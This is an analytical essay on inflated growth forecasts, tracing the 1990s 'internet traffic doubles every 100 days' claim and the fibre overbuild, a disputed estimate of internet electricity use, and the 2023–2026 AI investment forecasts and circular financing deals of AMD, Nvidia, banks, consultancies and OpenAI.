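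The figure also described capacity rather than traffic. In a Stanford talk, *The future of the Internet*, O'Dell (2000) explained that when UUNET staff spoke of the network doubling about every four months, they meant its capacity, which they measured by multiplying the speed of each link by its length. By this measure, replacing a link with one four times as fast quadruples that link's contribution to the total, even if traffic stays the same. A new transatlantic cable adds thousands of miles on the day it opens, when it may carry almost no traffic.

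WorldCom's managers told Dreazen they had not misled anyone. Vint Cerf, a senior vice president there and one of the internet's early architects, called the figure an honest description of the demand they saw from customers. Odlyzko's research supports part of this defence. In the same discussion, he found that O'Dell and John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, had mostly been talking about UUNET's own capacity. Sidgmore had also said at a 1998 event that the rest of the industry was growing more slowly. When another industry insider at that event asked him about traffic, he answered about capacity, apparently without either noticing.

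The defence doesn't cover what UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the *Washington Post* in September 2000, which was that internet *usage* had doubled every three months for five years. By the end of that year, O'Dell had written in an email that traffic was doubling once a year while capacity grew eightfold. Boyne may have repeated a slogan without checking it, and these accounts don't establish what he believed.

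### What the measurements showed

K. G. Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at the rival telecoms company AT&T, had published a much lower estimate two years earlier. Their paper *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) put internet traffic growth at about 100% a year, or one doubling.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year, so it grows about 12.6-fold (2^3.65). Over three years it grows nearly 2,000-fold, compared with 8-fold if it doubles yearly. The table applies both rates to a starting point of 3,250 terabytes a month, the middle of Coffman and Odlyzko's range for December 1997, and compares the results with their later estimates for US backbones.

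| December | Doubling every 100 days (terabytes a month) | Doubling every year | Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 3,250 | 3,250 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 41,000 | 6,500 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 512,000 | 13,000 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 6,400,000 | 26,000 | 20,000–35,000 |

If the outcome in 2000 was 27,500 terabytes, the middle of the last range, the interested projection was 234 times too high. Splitting that error as before gives a factor of 247 for the gap between the two projections and 0.95 for the error they shared, so the outsiders shared essentially none of it. The weakness of this test is that Coffman and Odlyzko supplied both the lower projection and the outcome, working from patchy data. But official figures from the Australian carrier Telstra also showed traffic almost exactly doubling each year from 1997 to 2000, and even the threefold annual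 growth estimated by the consulting firm RHK would have produced only about 88,000 terabytes.

Anyone could have used public numbers to test the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko started with the traffic on the well-measured government backbone at the end of 1994 and calculated the result of six years of growth at that rate. By the end of 2000, each of 150 million American users would have been receiving 5 million bits per second around the clock, when most people had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second.

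People kept repeating the claim partly because it had once been true. Traffic grew about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, as web browsers became easy to use, online services such as AOL connected their subscribers to the internet, and flat-rate pricing encouraged people to stay online. Growth then fell back to its earlier rate.

In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the mailing list what they had believed about the claim at the time, and a reply by Young (2010), in *off-topic*, preserves his summary of their answers. Many veteran engineers at large networks had been sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but they hadn't said so in public. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at one carrier, Genuity, feared that if they reported slower growth, people would think they were losing market share. The claim also helped in budget fights, because expansion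 plans got less scrutiny when demand was thought to be exploding. AT&T's own internet division told customers that traffic grew tenfold a year until Odlyzko talked its managers out of it at the end of 2000, and to his surprise many of them seemed disappointed.

People who know the truth can cause this kind of bias just by keeping quiet, because the highest number then goes unchallenged. They need not lie or be too optimistic themselves.

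### The fibre overbuild

The 100-day doubling did more harm as a forecast than it would have done as a description of the recent past. Odlyzko reports in *Internet growth* that in 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre in the United States could not meet demand within the next few years. Two years earlier Jack Grubman, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, had recommended Level 3, arguing that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". Banks were earning large fees for helping such companies raise money.

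More than a dozen companies built networks. Dreazen reported that by September 2002 only 2.7% of the fibre installed across the United States was in use. That figure exaggerates the waste, because builders lay spare strands on purpose, since digging a trench costs far more than the fibre. Better equipment also added to the surplus. By 2002 one fibre could carry up to 800 billion bits per second, while all US backbone traffic at the end of 2000 averaged at most about 106 billion.

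Prices fell by an average of 65% a year for two years. If a carrier's traffic doubles while its price drops by 65%, its revenue falls by 30%, because 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. It would need nearly three times the traffic to keep its revenue level, and it would still owe interest on the money it had borrowed to build. Most of the long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy protection, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, although WorldCom had also hidden its condition with billions of dollars in false accounts. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost more than 95% of their value. Odlyzko estimated that spending on unneeded networks came to $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere, as quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). His estimate covers unnecessary construction, not investors' losses.

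Coffman and Odlyzko found that internet traffic grew steadily from 1997 to 2000, and they blamed the crash on investors realising that the growth they had been counting on was a fantasy. It is hard to say how much of the building one false statistic caused. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, told Dreazen that nobody had forced these companies to build so many redundant networks. Cheap capital might have led them to overbuild even on a lower forecast.

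### Coal and the internet

A similar belief about growth supported a forecast of electricity demand. *The Internet Begins with Coal*, published by the technology analyst Mark Mills in May 1999, estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that computing equipment as a whole used 13%. Mills expected the share to reach half within a decade. He told Congress the following February that web traffic was still doubling every several months. According to RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, he had written the report for the Greening Earth Society, which was funded by the Western Fuels Association, a coal organisation. If the digital economy depended on coal, limits on coal under the Kyoto climate treaty would look like a threat to growth, a connection Mills drew himself.

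Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, checked his calculation line by line and replaced his assumptions with measurements where they had them (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999, *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*). The table gives the largest items in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Equipment | Mills | Koomey and colleagues | Main correction |
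| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainframes for large web companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW per machine with cooling, not 250 kW |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills had counted websites as servers, at 1.5 kW each instead of 0.3 kW |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Electricity per minute of calls, from a phone company |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 0.2 kW for a typical PC, not 1 kW |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | 0.2 kW, and seven hours of internet use a week, not twelve |

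The corrections cut Mills's total of 295 TWh about eightfold, which would reduce the internet's share of US electricity to roughly 1%. Koomey and colleagues called their estimate preliminary and did not revise his growth forecast. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) drew on a fuller count and estimated that all office, telecoms and network equipment accounted for about 3% of US electricity, including the power needed to manufacture it, compared with Mills's 13%.

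Koomey's sponsor, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), also had a policy interest. His numbers deserve more trust because other people could check them with a power meter. National statistics also supported him, since electricity sales grew 2.6% a year in the decade to 1995 but only 2.1% a year afterwards, just as internet use took off. Mills's large mistakes all pushed his total up. Koomey therefore accused him of wilful error, but sincere wishful thinking could have produced the same pattern.

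Mills had defenders. Lewis (2009), in *Mark Mills*, asked whether the spread of electronic devices had proved him right. But computing did not come close to using half of US electricity by 2008. In Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026), the energy economist Severin Borenstein explains that forecasters in the late 1990s missed how much more efficient computers would become. Usage rose twentyfold while electricity consumption less than doubled, so a forecaster could have predicted the demand for computing correctly and still badly overestimated the demand for power.

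### Why only one forecast fulfilled itself

UUNET's capacity did grow about as fast as O'Dell described. By his figures, it rose from 38,000 units in mid-1998 to a little over 250,000 a year later, doubling about every four and a half months. UUNET decided how much capacity to buy, so it could make a forecast of its own capacity come true by placing orders. It had no such control over how much data people sent. O'Dell told his Stanford audience that his job was to have the capacity ready when the company needed it, and that the sales people's job was to make sure the company needed it.

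Moore's law is likewise a forecast about supply. Chipmakers could keep pace with it and still lose money, as memory makers sometimes did. Moore said in 1997 that memory prices had fallen by 80% in a year and output had not risen fivefold to compensate. But in each earlier slump, he said, cheaper memory had eventually created enough new demand for the industry to recover, because makers of PCs and other devices kept putting more memory in their products. Revenue from those sales helped to pay for the next generation of factories, so Moore's law depended on demand as well as engineering, and for decades both were sufficient.

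Network builders were counting on the same response, and the evidence available at the time was discouraging. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. Its press release reported afternoon traffic above 80 of the available 90 megabits per second, but the daily records that Coffman and Odlyzko examined showed that traffic had risen by less than a third. On the equivalent Swiss link, traffic grew 88% a year between 1996 and early 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. Over the whole period traffic grew about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold, so the share of capacity in use fell to roughly a fifth of its starting level. Price did not hold back traffic on either network, because both served universities, whose users didn't pay by the byte.

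Chipmakers that believed Moore's law worked harder to meet it, which made it more accurate, but carriers that believed in the traffic boom built competing networks for the same customers. If ten carriers each build enough capacity for a fifth of the market, they have built twice what it needs even when the traffic forecast is right, and the resulting price war can ruin them all.

There was already reason to doubt Sidgmore's growth figures in 1998. Coffman and Odlyzko noted in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that he had claimed in a single interview that WorldCom's internet revenue was doubling each year and that UUNET's bandwidth was growing tenfold. If both claims were true, revenue per unit of bandwidth was falling by 80% a year, but UUNET had not cut its prices by nearly that much.

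## Investment forecasts by chipmakers, banks and consultants

Most of the AI investment forecasts by chipmakers, banks and consultants that can be checked so far were too low, even though these firms earn money from the spending they forecast and so might be expected to overestimate it. Telecoms companies made the opposite mistake in the 1990s, when they expected too much demand and built far too much network. The AI forecasts for 2030 are much larger and can't be checked yet.

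### AMD's market estimates

AMD, which competes with Nvidia to sell AI chips, publishes forecasts of total sales by all suppliers in its markets. Most of these forecasts cover accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation in AI data centres.

| Date | Annual sales | Target year | What AMD counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | $150 billion | 2027 | Accelerators |
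| December 2023 | $400 billion | 2027 | Accelerators |
| June 2025 | $500 billion | 2028 | Accelerators |
| November 2025 | Over $1 trillion | 2030 | Accelerators, general-purpose processors (CPUs) and networking chips for data centres |
| July 2026 | $1.4 trillion | 2030 | Accelerators, perhaps with the systems around them |
| September 2026 | $2–3 trillion | 2030 | Probably all of AMD's markets |
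| October 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | 2030 | Accelerators |

AMD's December 2023 estimate of the AI market proved too low, though the title of Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast* (2023) suggests it looked extravagant at the time. AMD had raised its starting market size from $30 billion to $45 billion and its assumed annual growth from 50% to 70%, according to Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate*. These changes raised the implied market for 2025 from about $68 billion to about $130 billion. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports that Nvidia alone sold $43.0 billion of data-centre computing hardware in the quarter to October 2025, an annual rate of $172 billion.

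AMD's forecast of $400 billion for all suppliers in 2027 will probably turn out too low as well. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $75 billion in the quarter to April 2026, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, and $89.0 billion in the next quarter, according to NVIDIA (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* gives $107.6 billion for the quarter to October. With the company's guidance for the current quarter, that makes about $390 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2027. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 75% the year after, which would bring data-centre sales to roughly $690 billion. This includes networking equipment, which AMD's forecast left out, but even if networking makes up a quarter of the total, Nvidia alone would sell more than $500 billion of computing hardware that year.

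The later rows of the table make AMD's forecast revisions look larger than they were. CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share* explains that the $1 trillion forecast from November 2025 covered more products than the $500 billion forecast from June. In July 2026 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that $500 billion "looks conservative" and raised it to $1.4 trillion, according to Futurum's *AMD Advancing AI 2026*, but the target year also moved from 2028 to 2030. AMD's slides from that month (AMD, 2026) put the market at about $200 billion in 2025. Growth at a steady rate from there to $1.4 trillion in 2030 would give about $640 billion in 2028, less than 30% above AMD's earlier estimate for that year. Part of that increase may also reflect a wider definition, since S&P Global (2026) describes the $1.4 trillion as a market for accelerators and systems.

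AMD raised its estimate of the 2030 server CPU market from just over $120 billion to about $220 billion in three months, according to Wang (2026) in *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030*. AMD explained that AI agents need more CPUs, which may well be right. Still, a 2030 figure that can nearly double in a quarter needs a wide range around it, and AMD's slides show a single path. Su told reporters, "No matter what, it's up and to the right," as quoted in GamesBeat's *Why AMD CEO Lisa Su is so confident about the AI boom*.

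AMD gains when investors believe its market forecasts. Its shares rose about 6% on the day in September 2026 when its finance chief raised the forecast for the 2030 market from about $2 trillion to between $2 trillion and $3 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Spikes 6%*. A company that starts with a low forecast and revises it upwards can see its shares rise several times, so the highest forecast it could defend isn't always the one that benefits it most.

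### Nvidia's $3 trillion to $4 trillion

Nvidia forecasts what its customers will spend, which includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips.

| Date | Amount | Target year | What Nvidia counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | $1 trillion a year | 2028 | Data-centre capital expenditure |
| August 2025 | $3–4 trillion | End of the decade | AI infrastructure, either per year or in total |
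| November 2025 | $3–4 trillion a year | End of the decade | AI infrastructure |
| February 2026 | $3–4 trillion a year | 2029 or 2030 | AI infrastructure |
| March 2026 | At least $1 trillion in total | Through 2027 | Nvidia's own sales of its newest chips |
| August 2026 | $1.3 trillion a year | 2027 | Capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies |

The amount in Nvidia's forecast has stayed at $3 trillion to $4 trillion since August 2025, but reports have described it differently. Wealth Professional's *Nvidia bets on a US$4 trillion AI boom* didn't say whether it was an annual figure. By November, Fortune (2025) was describing it as annual spending across the industry. The investment firm Janus Henderson later described it as annual spending by the large cloud companies alone. The five largest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, will have spent nearly $1.2 trillion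 in 2025 and 2026 together. If the forecast were the total for 2025 to 2030, their spending would have to drop below its 2026 level. If it were an annual figure, their spending would have to grow by 41% to 52% a year until 2030.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December 2025 that about half of the forecast spending would come from replacing CPU-based systems with accelerated ones, according to TMTPost (2025). If the forecast is annual, that is at least $1.5 trillion a year. McKinsey expects data centres for non-AI computing to need $1.5 trillion in total to 2030. For Nvidia's forecast to hold, either replacing ordinary computing systems must cost far more than McKinsey expects, or the replacements must also do a great deal of new work.

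Nvidia's commitments to suppliers are some evidence that it believes its forecasts, at least for the next few years, because it would lose heavily if demand collapsed. Tom's Hardware reports that it has promised them $390 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, including $203 billion in the fiscal year that roughly matches 2027. Only $26 billion falls in the fiscal year ending in January 2030 or later, so the commitments are little evidence of what Nvidia expects for 2030, though few suppliers sign contracts that far ahead. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, mostly for a campus that will serve OpenAI, so it is helping to finance some of the demand it forecasts.

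### Why bank analysts guessed too low

Bank and brokerage analysts forecast the capital expenditure of each large cloud company, and data firms average their forecasts into a consensus. Strategists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs reported in late 2025 that the consensus implied growth of about 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025, but actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. The spending totals in *The global build-out race*, a July 2026 study by the German consultancy Roland Berger, support this. The table applies the 20% growth rate to those totals and adds the consensus for 2026.

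| Year | Start-of-year consensus for the five companies | Spending | Spending above consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | About $185 billion | $239 billion | 29% |
| 2025 | About $287 billion | $412 billion | 44% |
| 2026 | $528 billion | $755 billion (July estimate) | 43% |

Forecasts made further ahead were less accurate. In January 2025, analysts expected the five companies to spend $300 billion in 2026, but the companies spent more than that in 2025.

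This seems to run against the banks' interest. They earn fees when cloud companies borrow, and Roland Berger reports that these companies issued more than $120 billion of debt in 2025, compared with less than $30 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Research on analysts' incentives also suggests that their forecasts would be optimistic. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) found that among equally accurate US analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a more prestigious employer. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when an analyst covered companies whose shares the employer had underwritten. In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) found that analysts tended to start the year with forecasts that were too high and then cut them to a level the company could beat, especially when the company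 or its managers were about to sell shares.

Both studies concern profits, however, and capital expenditure is a cost. When analysts raised their estimate of AMD's capital expenditure for 2026 by 84%, they cut their estimate of its free cash flow by 14%, according to S&P Global. An analyst who wants to flatter Amazon therefore has a reason to forecast less spending, but one who wants to flatter Nvidia has a reason to forecast more spending by its customers. Because a bank can have an interest in both high and low forecasts, low forecasts for cloud companies don't prove that its analysts resisted that interest.

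Another explanation fits the timing better, which is that analysts mostly wait for companies to announce their budgets. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Meta had said it would spend up to $135 billion that year, after $72 billion in 2025, and Google up to $185 billion, after $91 billion. By then the expected total for the top five had risen by about $120 billion since the start of the year, according to the summary site VectorShift. That was roughly half of the revision analysts made by July. Forecasts made after the announcements also tend to be closer to actual spending. In spring 2025 the investment newsletter I/O Fund expected four of the five companies to spend nearly $330 billion that year, and they spent about $376 billion.

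Few companies announce budgets for 2028 or 2029, and analysts' forecasts flatten out in those years. The July 2026 consensus is that the five companies will spend $884 billion in 2027, $937 billion in 2028 and $977 billion in 2029, growth of about 9% a year after 83% in 2026. Kress's figure for 2027 alone is $1.3 trillion, according to Under30CEO's *Nvidia Earnings Top $96B as AI Buildout Accelerates*. Nvidia's figure for the end of the decade is three to four times the analysts' figure for 2029.

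The main reason to doubt Nvidia's forecast is that the five companies may not have enough cash. They will spend about 98% of their operating cash flow on capital projects in 2026. Analysts expect that cash flow to reach about $1.46 trillion in 2029, so spending $3 trillion a year would require either enormous borrowing or AI revenue that the analysts have not yet included in their forecasts. Such revenue is plausible, since analysts have underestimated this industry three years in a row. But they did so when companies could still pay for most of the growth from their existing businesses.

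### McKinsey's three scenarios

McKinsey advises many of the companies that build, power and equip data centres. *The cost of compute*, which it published in April 2025, gives three scenarios for AI data centres from 2025 to 2030.

| Scenario | AI capacity added | Capital expenditure | Growth in AI capacity per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained demand | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion | 23% |
| Middle | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion | 31% |
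| Accelerated demand | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion | 40% |

McKinsey's figures imply about 31 GW of AI capacity at the start of 2025. Even in its lowest scenario, capacity grows to about 109 GW, three and a half times that. McKinsey warns that demand could fall short if companies fail to get value from AI, but none of its scenarios includes a fall in demand or a year in which building stops.

McKinsey's three spending totals all fit one formula almost exactly, about $1.1 trillion plus $33 billion for each gigawatt of capacity added, so McKinsey seems to have varied only how much capacity the industry adds. The fixed $1.1 trillion is presumably mostly for replacement chips, since McKinsey assumed companies would replace accelerators every four years, according to the notes in the bank MUFG's chart of the estimate, *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025). The cost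 of a gigawatt and the life of a chip appear to be the same in all three scenarios, though changing either could move the total by about a trillion dollars.

A more basic question is whether more efficient AI will need fewer chips. McKinsey noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported cutting training costs about 18-fold and running costs about 36-fold compared with an OpenAI model. It judged that companies would probably spend such savings on more experiments and training. That judgement has held up well so far, but a scenario exercise could have tested what would happen if the savings reduced demand for chips instead. Forecasters of internet electricity use should have run a similar test in 1999.

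McKinsey based the "$7 trillion race" in its title on the middle of three scenarios. It added $1.5 trillion for non-AI computing to that scenario's $5.2 trillion and rounded up the $6.7 trillion total. Later accounts omitted the range and treated the one scenario as a forecast. IT Brew's *Is $7 trillion really the magic number to get AI data centers* attributed the whole sum to AI data centres, although it also quoted an expert who found the figure reasonable only in "an idealized situation" with steady demand. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) cited the $6.7 trillion in support of Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who had written that trillions of dollars of infrastructure still needed building. McKinsey's own *Data centers* used the words "we predict" when it said that spending could reach $7 trillion.

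### Two later models

ITPro's *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate* reports McKinsey's 2026 estimate that US data-centre demand will grow by about 27% a year, to 121 GW in 2030. McKinsey acknowledged some signs of a bubble, such as start-ups worth billions of dollars with no product on sale. As evidence against a bubble, it cited contracts for the capacity and the fact that large cloud companies had raised their capital spending by about 50% a year since 2022. The contracts are real evidence, but the spending is weaker evidence because telecoms companies were also spending heavily just before their crash.

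Roland Berger models only one path, in which worldwide capacity grows from 88 GW in 2025 to 224 GW in 2030 and 341 GW in 2035. The firm calls the risk of a correction "non-negligible" and suggests that companies may need scenario-based planning, but it gives no figures for a correction and expects any slowdown to be short.

Roland Berger's forecast of 224 GW for 2030 is close to the 219 GW in McKinsey's middle scenario, but they differ on how much of the total AI will use. McKinsey expects AI to use 156 GW, while Roland Berger expects about half of its total, or 112 GW. Roland Berger's only forecast for AI is therefore almost the same as McKinsey's lowest scenario. Their forecasts for the United States are also further apart than they look, because Roland Berger's 130 GW covers all of North America and counts the power for whole buildings, while McKinsey's 121 GW counts only the computing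 equipment.

The consultancies' forecasts are not independent of the chipmakers and banks either. McKinsey lists Nvidia's reports to investors among the sources for its demand model. Roland Berger based its model partly on revenue expectations for Nvidia and Broadcom and on estimates of cloud companies' capital expenditure. It then compared the result with a survey of 70 European executives, all of whom operated data centres or sold to them. If Nvidia, the analysts and both consultancies all expect strong growth, that amounts to fewer than four independent opinions. Similarly, the American agencies that repeated the 100-day doubling claim all relied on one source.

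### Testing the range against spending so far

McKinsey's later investment figures can't show whether its 2025 range was wide enough. In September 2026 it estimated that year's AI investment at $769 billion by doubling the first-half total, according to the news agency ANI. On the same measure, the 2025 total was $145 billion, about a third of what the five cloud companies spent, so the measure must cover something different.

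The five companies' own spending gives a rougher but more useful test. The table takes their totals for 2025 and 2026 and extends them in three ways. The last column adds 50% for all other buyers, which is a guess. Customers outside the large cloud companies made up 44% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026, but part of the cloud companies' spending goes on things like warehouses.

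| Spending after 2026 | Five companies, 2025–2030 | With other buyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves in 2027 and stays there | $2.7 trillion | $4.0 trillion |
| Follows the analysts' consensus, then stays flat in 2030 | $4.9 trillion | $7.4 trillion |
| Reaches $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $3 trillion in 2030, as Nvidia expects | $9.5 trillion | $14.2 trillion |

With non-AI computing included, McKinsey's scenarios range from $5.2 trillion to $9.4 trillion. The analysts' path falls within that range, not far above the headline figure. Nvidia's path ends well above the range, and the slump ends below it. Halving spending is not an extreme assumption, because the five companies would still spend more each year than they did in 2024.

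## OpenAI's compute and revenue projections

Nvidia's forecast can come true only if its customers can fund their purchases, and OpenAI is one of the largest. Between January 2025 and September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's spending plans at $500 billion, then $1.4 trillion, then $600 billion, then $856 billion. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods and some include money that other companies would spend.

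| Date | Amount | What it covered | OpenAI's revenue projection for 2030 | Financing sought around that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | $500 billion | Data centres that OpenAI and its partners would build over four years | None given | $100 billion from the partners, to start at once |
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Letters of intent for 30 GW | $200 billion | Up to $100 billion, at a valuation of perhaps $830 billion |
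| February 2026 | About $600 billion | OpenAI's compute spending through 2030 | Over $280 billion | $110 billion, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 | $350 billion | A computing deal, then $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion |

### What each figure covered

The $500 billion was the target for investment in Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. The partners announced it at the White House the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, disputed that they had even the first $100 billion. Tangermann (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* that more than a year after the announcement, OpenAI still owned no data centres outright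 and bought capacity from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon.

The $1.4 trillion was the estimated cost of the 30 GW covered by OpenAI's letters of intent, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026*. Either side can usually withdraw from a letter of intent. OpenAI was using 1.9 GW in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X in November 2025 that the commitments ran over eight years, but much of the coverage treated them as due by 2030. Futurism (2026) described the February target of $600 billion as well under half of the original commitment. If OpenAI spread $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years, it would spend $875 billion in the first five, and less if spending grew each year. So the February target was a cut of about a third at most.

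The type of cost being counted probably changed too. Dividing $1.4 trillion by 30 GW gives $47 billion per gigawatt, which looks like the price of building a site and filling it with chips. But a tenant doesn't pay that price up front. Suppose a partner spends $47 billion on a one-gigawatt site that opens at the start of 2029, and OpenAI rents it for $12 billion a year. The site would add $47 billion to a total of construction costs, but only $24 billion to a total of OpenAI's own spending through 2030. OpenAI could therefore have lowered its headline figure without cancelling any sites.

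OpenAI's revenue projections also suggest that much of the cut to its compute plans was a change of definition. From 2023 to 2025, its computing needs grew nine- to tenfold and its revenue about 13-fold, so the two rose roughly together. But between November 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI raised its projected revenue for 2030 by at least 40% while apparently cutting its compute plans by more than half. It may have expected its models to become much cheaper to run, but a change of definition is a simpler explanation.

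The rise to $856 billion may also partly reflect a change in definition. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that the February target was for compute, while the July figure covered computing power and infrastructure. The July figure comes from a presentation that the *Financial Times* obtained.

Each figure also suited its audience. A new president could take credit for $500 billion of American construction. The investors who heard $600 billion in February had grown nervous about the cost of data centres. OpenAI prepared the July presentation for a computing deal, where the other side would presumably like a customer with large plans. This pattern is consistent with OpenAI tailoring its numbers, but its plans may also have changed as its sales did. Distinguishing these explanations would require two figures with the same definition, given to different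 audiences in the same month, and no such pair has become public.

### The growth rate behind the revenue projection

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion. In November 2025 it projected revenue of $200 billion in 2030, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). Reaching that would take growth of 73% a year. Reaching the February projection would take 84% a year, and the July projection 93%.

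The July presentation projected revenue of roughly $36 billion for 2026 and projected that, from 2026 to 2030, OpenAI would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in. The table assumes that revenue grows steadily from $36 billion and that OpenAI's costs stay as planned.

| Growth per year after 2026 | Revenue in 2030 | Total revenue, 2026–2030 | Cash needed from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
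| 77% | $350 billion | $760 billion | $278 billion |
| 60% | $236 billion | $569 billion | $469 billion |
| 50% | $182 billion | $475 billion | $563 billion |

At 50% growth, OpenAI would need twice as much outside money as it planned, although its 2030 revenue would be only a little below its November 2025 projection. In practice, it would buy less computing power if sales disappointed, but how much less depends on which contracts it can cancel.

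OpenAI had told investors in May to expect a cash shortfall of $305 billion, so the July figure was an improvement even though the compute budget had grown since February. Stan attributes the improvement to partners financing much of the construction. That lowers OpenAI's cash needs now, but the partners will expect OpenAI to pay for the capacity later.

AI companies' revenue projections have also been too low. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's main rival, projected revenue of $15.2 billion for 2026. It took in $16.3 billion in the first six months and more than twice its projection within nine. OpenAI reached the $20 billion in annualised revenue that it had expected by the end of 2025. Neither projection was too high, although both companies were raising money and had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

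### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money, or the credit that comes with it, to buy from the supplier. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* describes a simple case from November 2025. Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud business, some of it running on Nvidia chips.

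In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, releasing the money as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of a planned 10 GW of Nvidia systems. The plan stalled in January 2026. According to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), Nvidia instead bought a $30 billion stake that did not depend on how many chips OpenAI installed. The purchase was part of a funding round that also included $50 billion from Amazon, another OpenAI supplier.

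At a cost of $47 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's original $10 billion per gigawatt would have covered about a fifth, leaving OpenAI to find $37 billion elsewhere. With each dollar from other sources, OpenAI would have bought $1.27 of capacity. If other investors had withdrawn $10 billion, OpenAI would have bought $12.7 billion less capacity, because Nvidia would have contributed less as OpenAI built less.

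The forecasts support each other in the same way. Nvidia can expect higher sales because OpenAI plans to buy 10 GW of its systems, and OpenAI can expect higher revenue because Nvidia's money will help it get the capacity to serve more customers. A bank deciding whether to lend to a data-centre builder may then take each forecast as confirmation of the other. But each assumes the other, and neither is much evidence of whether people will pay for what the chips produce.

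The arrangement could also make both forecasts come true for a few years. OpenAI would install the chips and Nvidia would record the sales, even if the capacity didn't earn back its cost. Chip sales are therefore weaker evidence of demand than payments from customers with no stake in either company.

Such deals have an innocent explanation, since a supplier often knows its customer's business better than a bank does and loses its investment if the customer fails. The $30 billion stake is also closer to an ordinary investment than the original plan was, because OpenAI doesn't have to install chips to receive it. But a supplier can gain from a sale even when the investment does badly, so its investment is weaker evidence than the same investment from someone who sells nothing to OpenAI.

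Suppliers can support a customer without giving it cash. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which designs chips, and Google have agreed to cover part of lenders' losses if Anthropic or one of its data-centre partners stops paying. Their guarantees make the loans cheaper, and both companies earn more as Anthropic deploys more of the chips that Google designed. Google also invests in Anthropic and resells Claude. The International Monetary Fund worries that if AI earned less than expected, such companies could face falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and the loss of promised revenue at the same time, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

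### The $70 billion that was $50 billion

In late September 2026, news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion. Two weeks later it emerged that the figure was almost $50 billion. Annualised revenue is itself a projection of what the company would earn over twelve months if its latest sales continued. OpenAI calculates it by adding its income from active subscriptions to what a year of recent usage would bring in.

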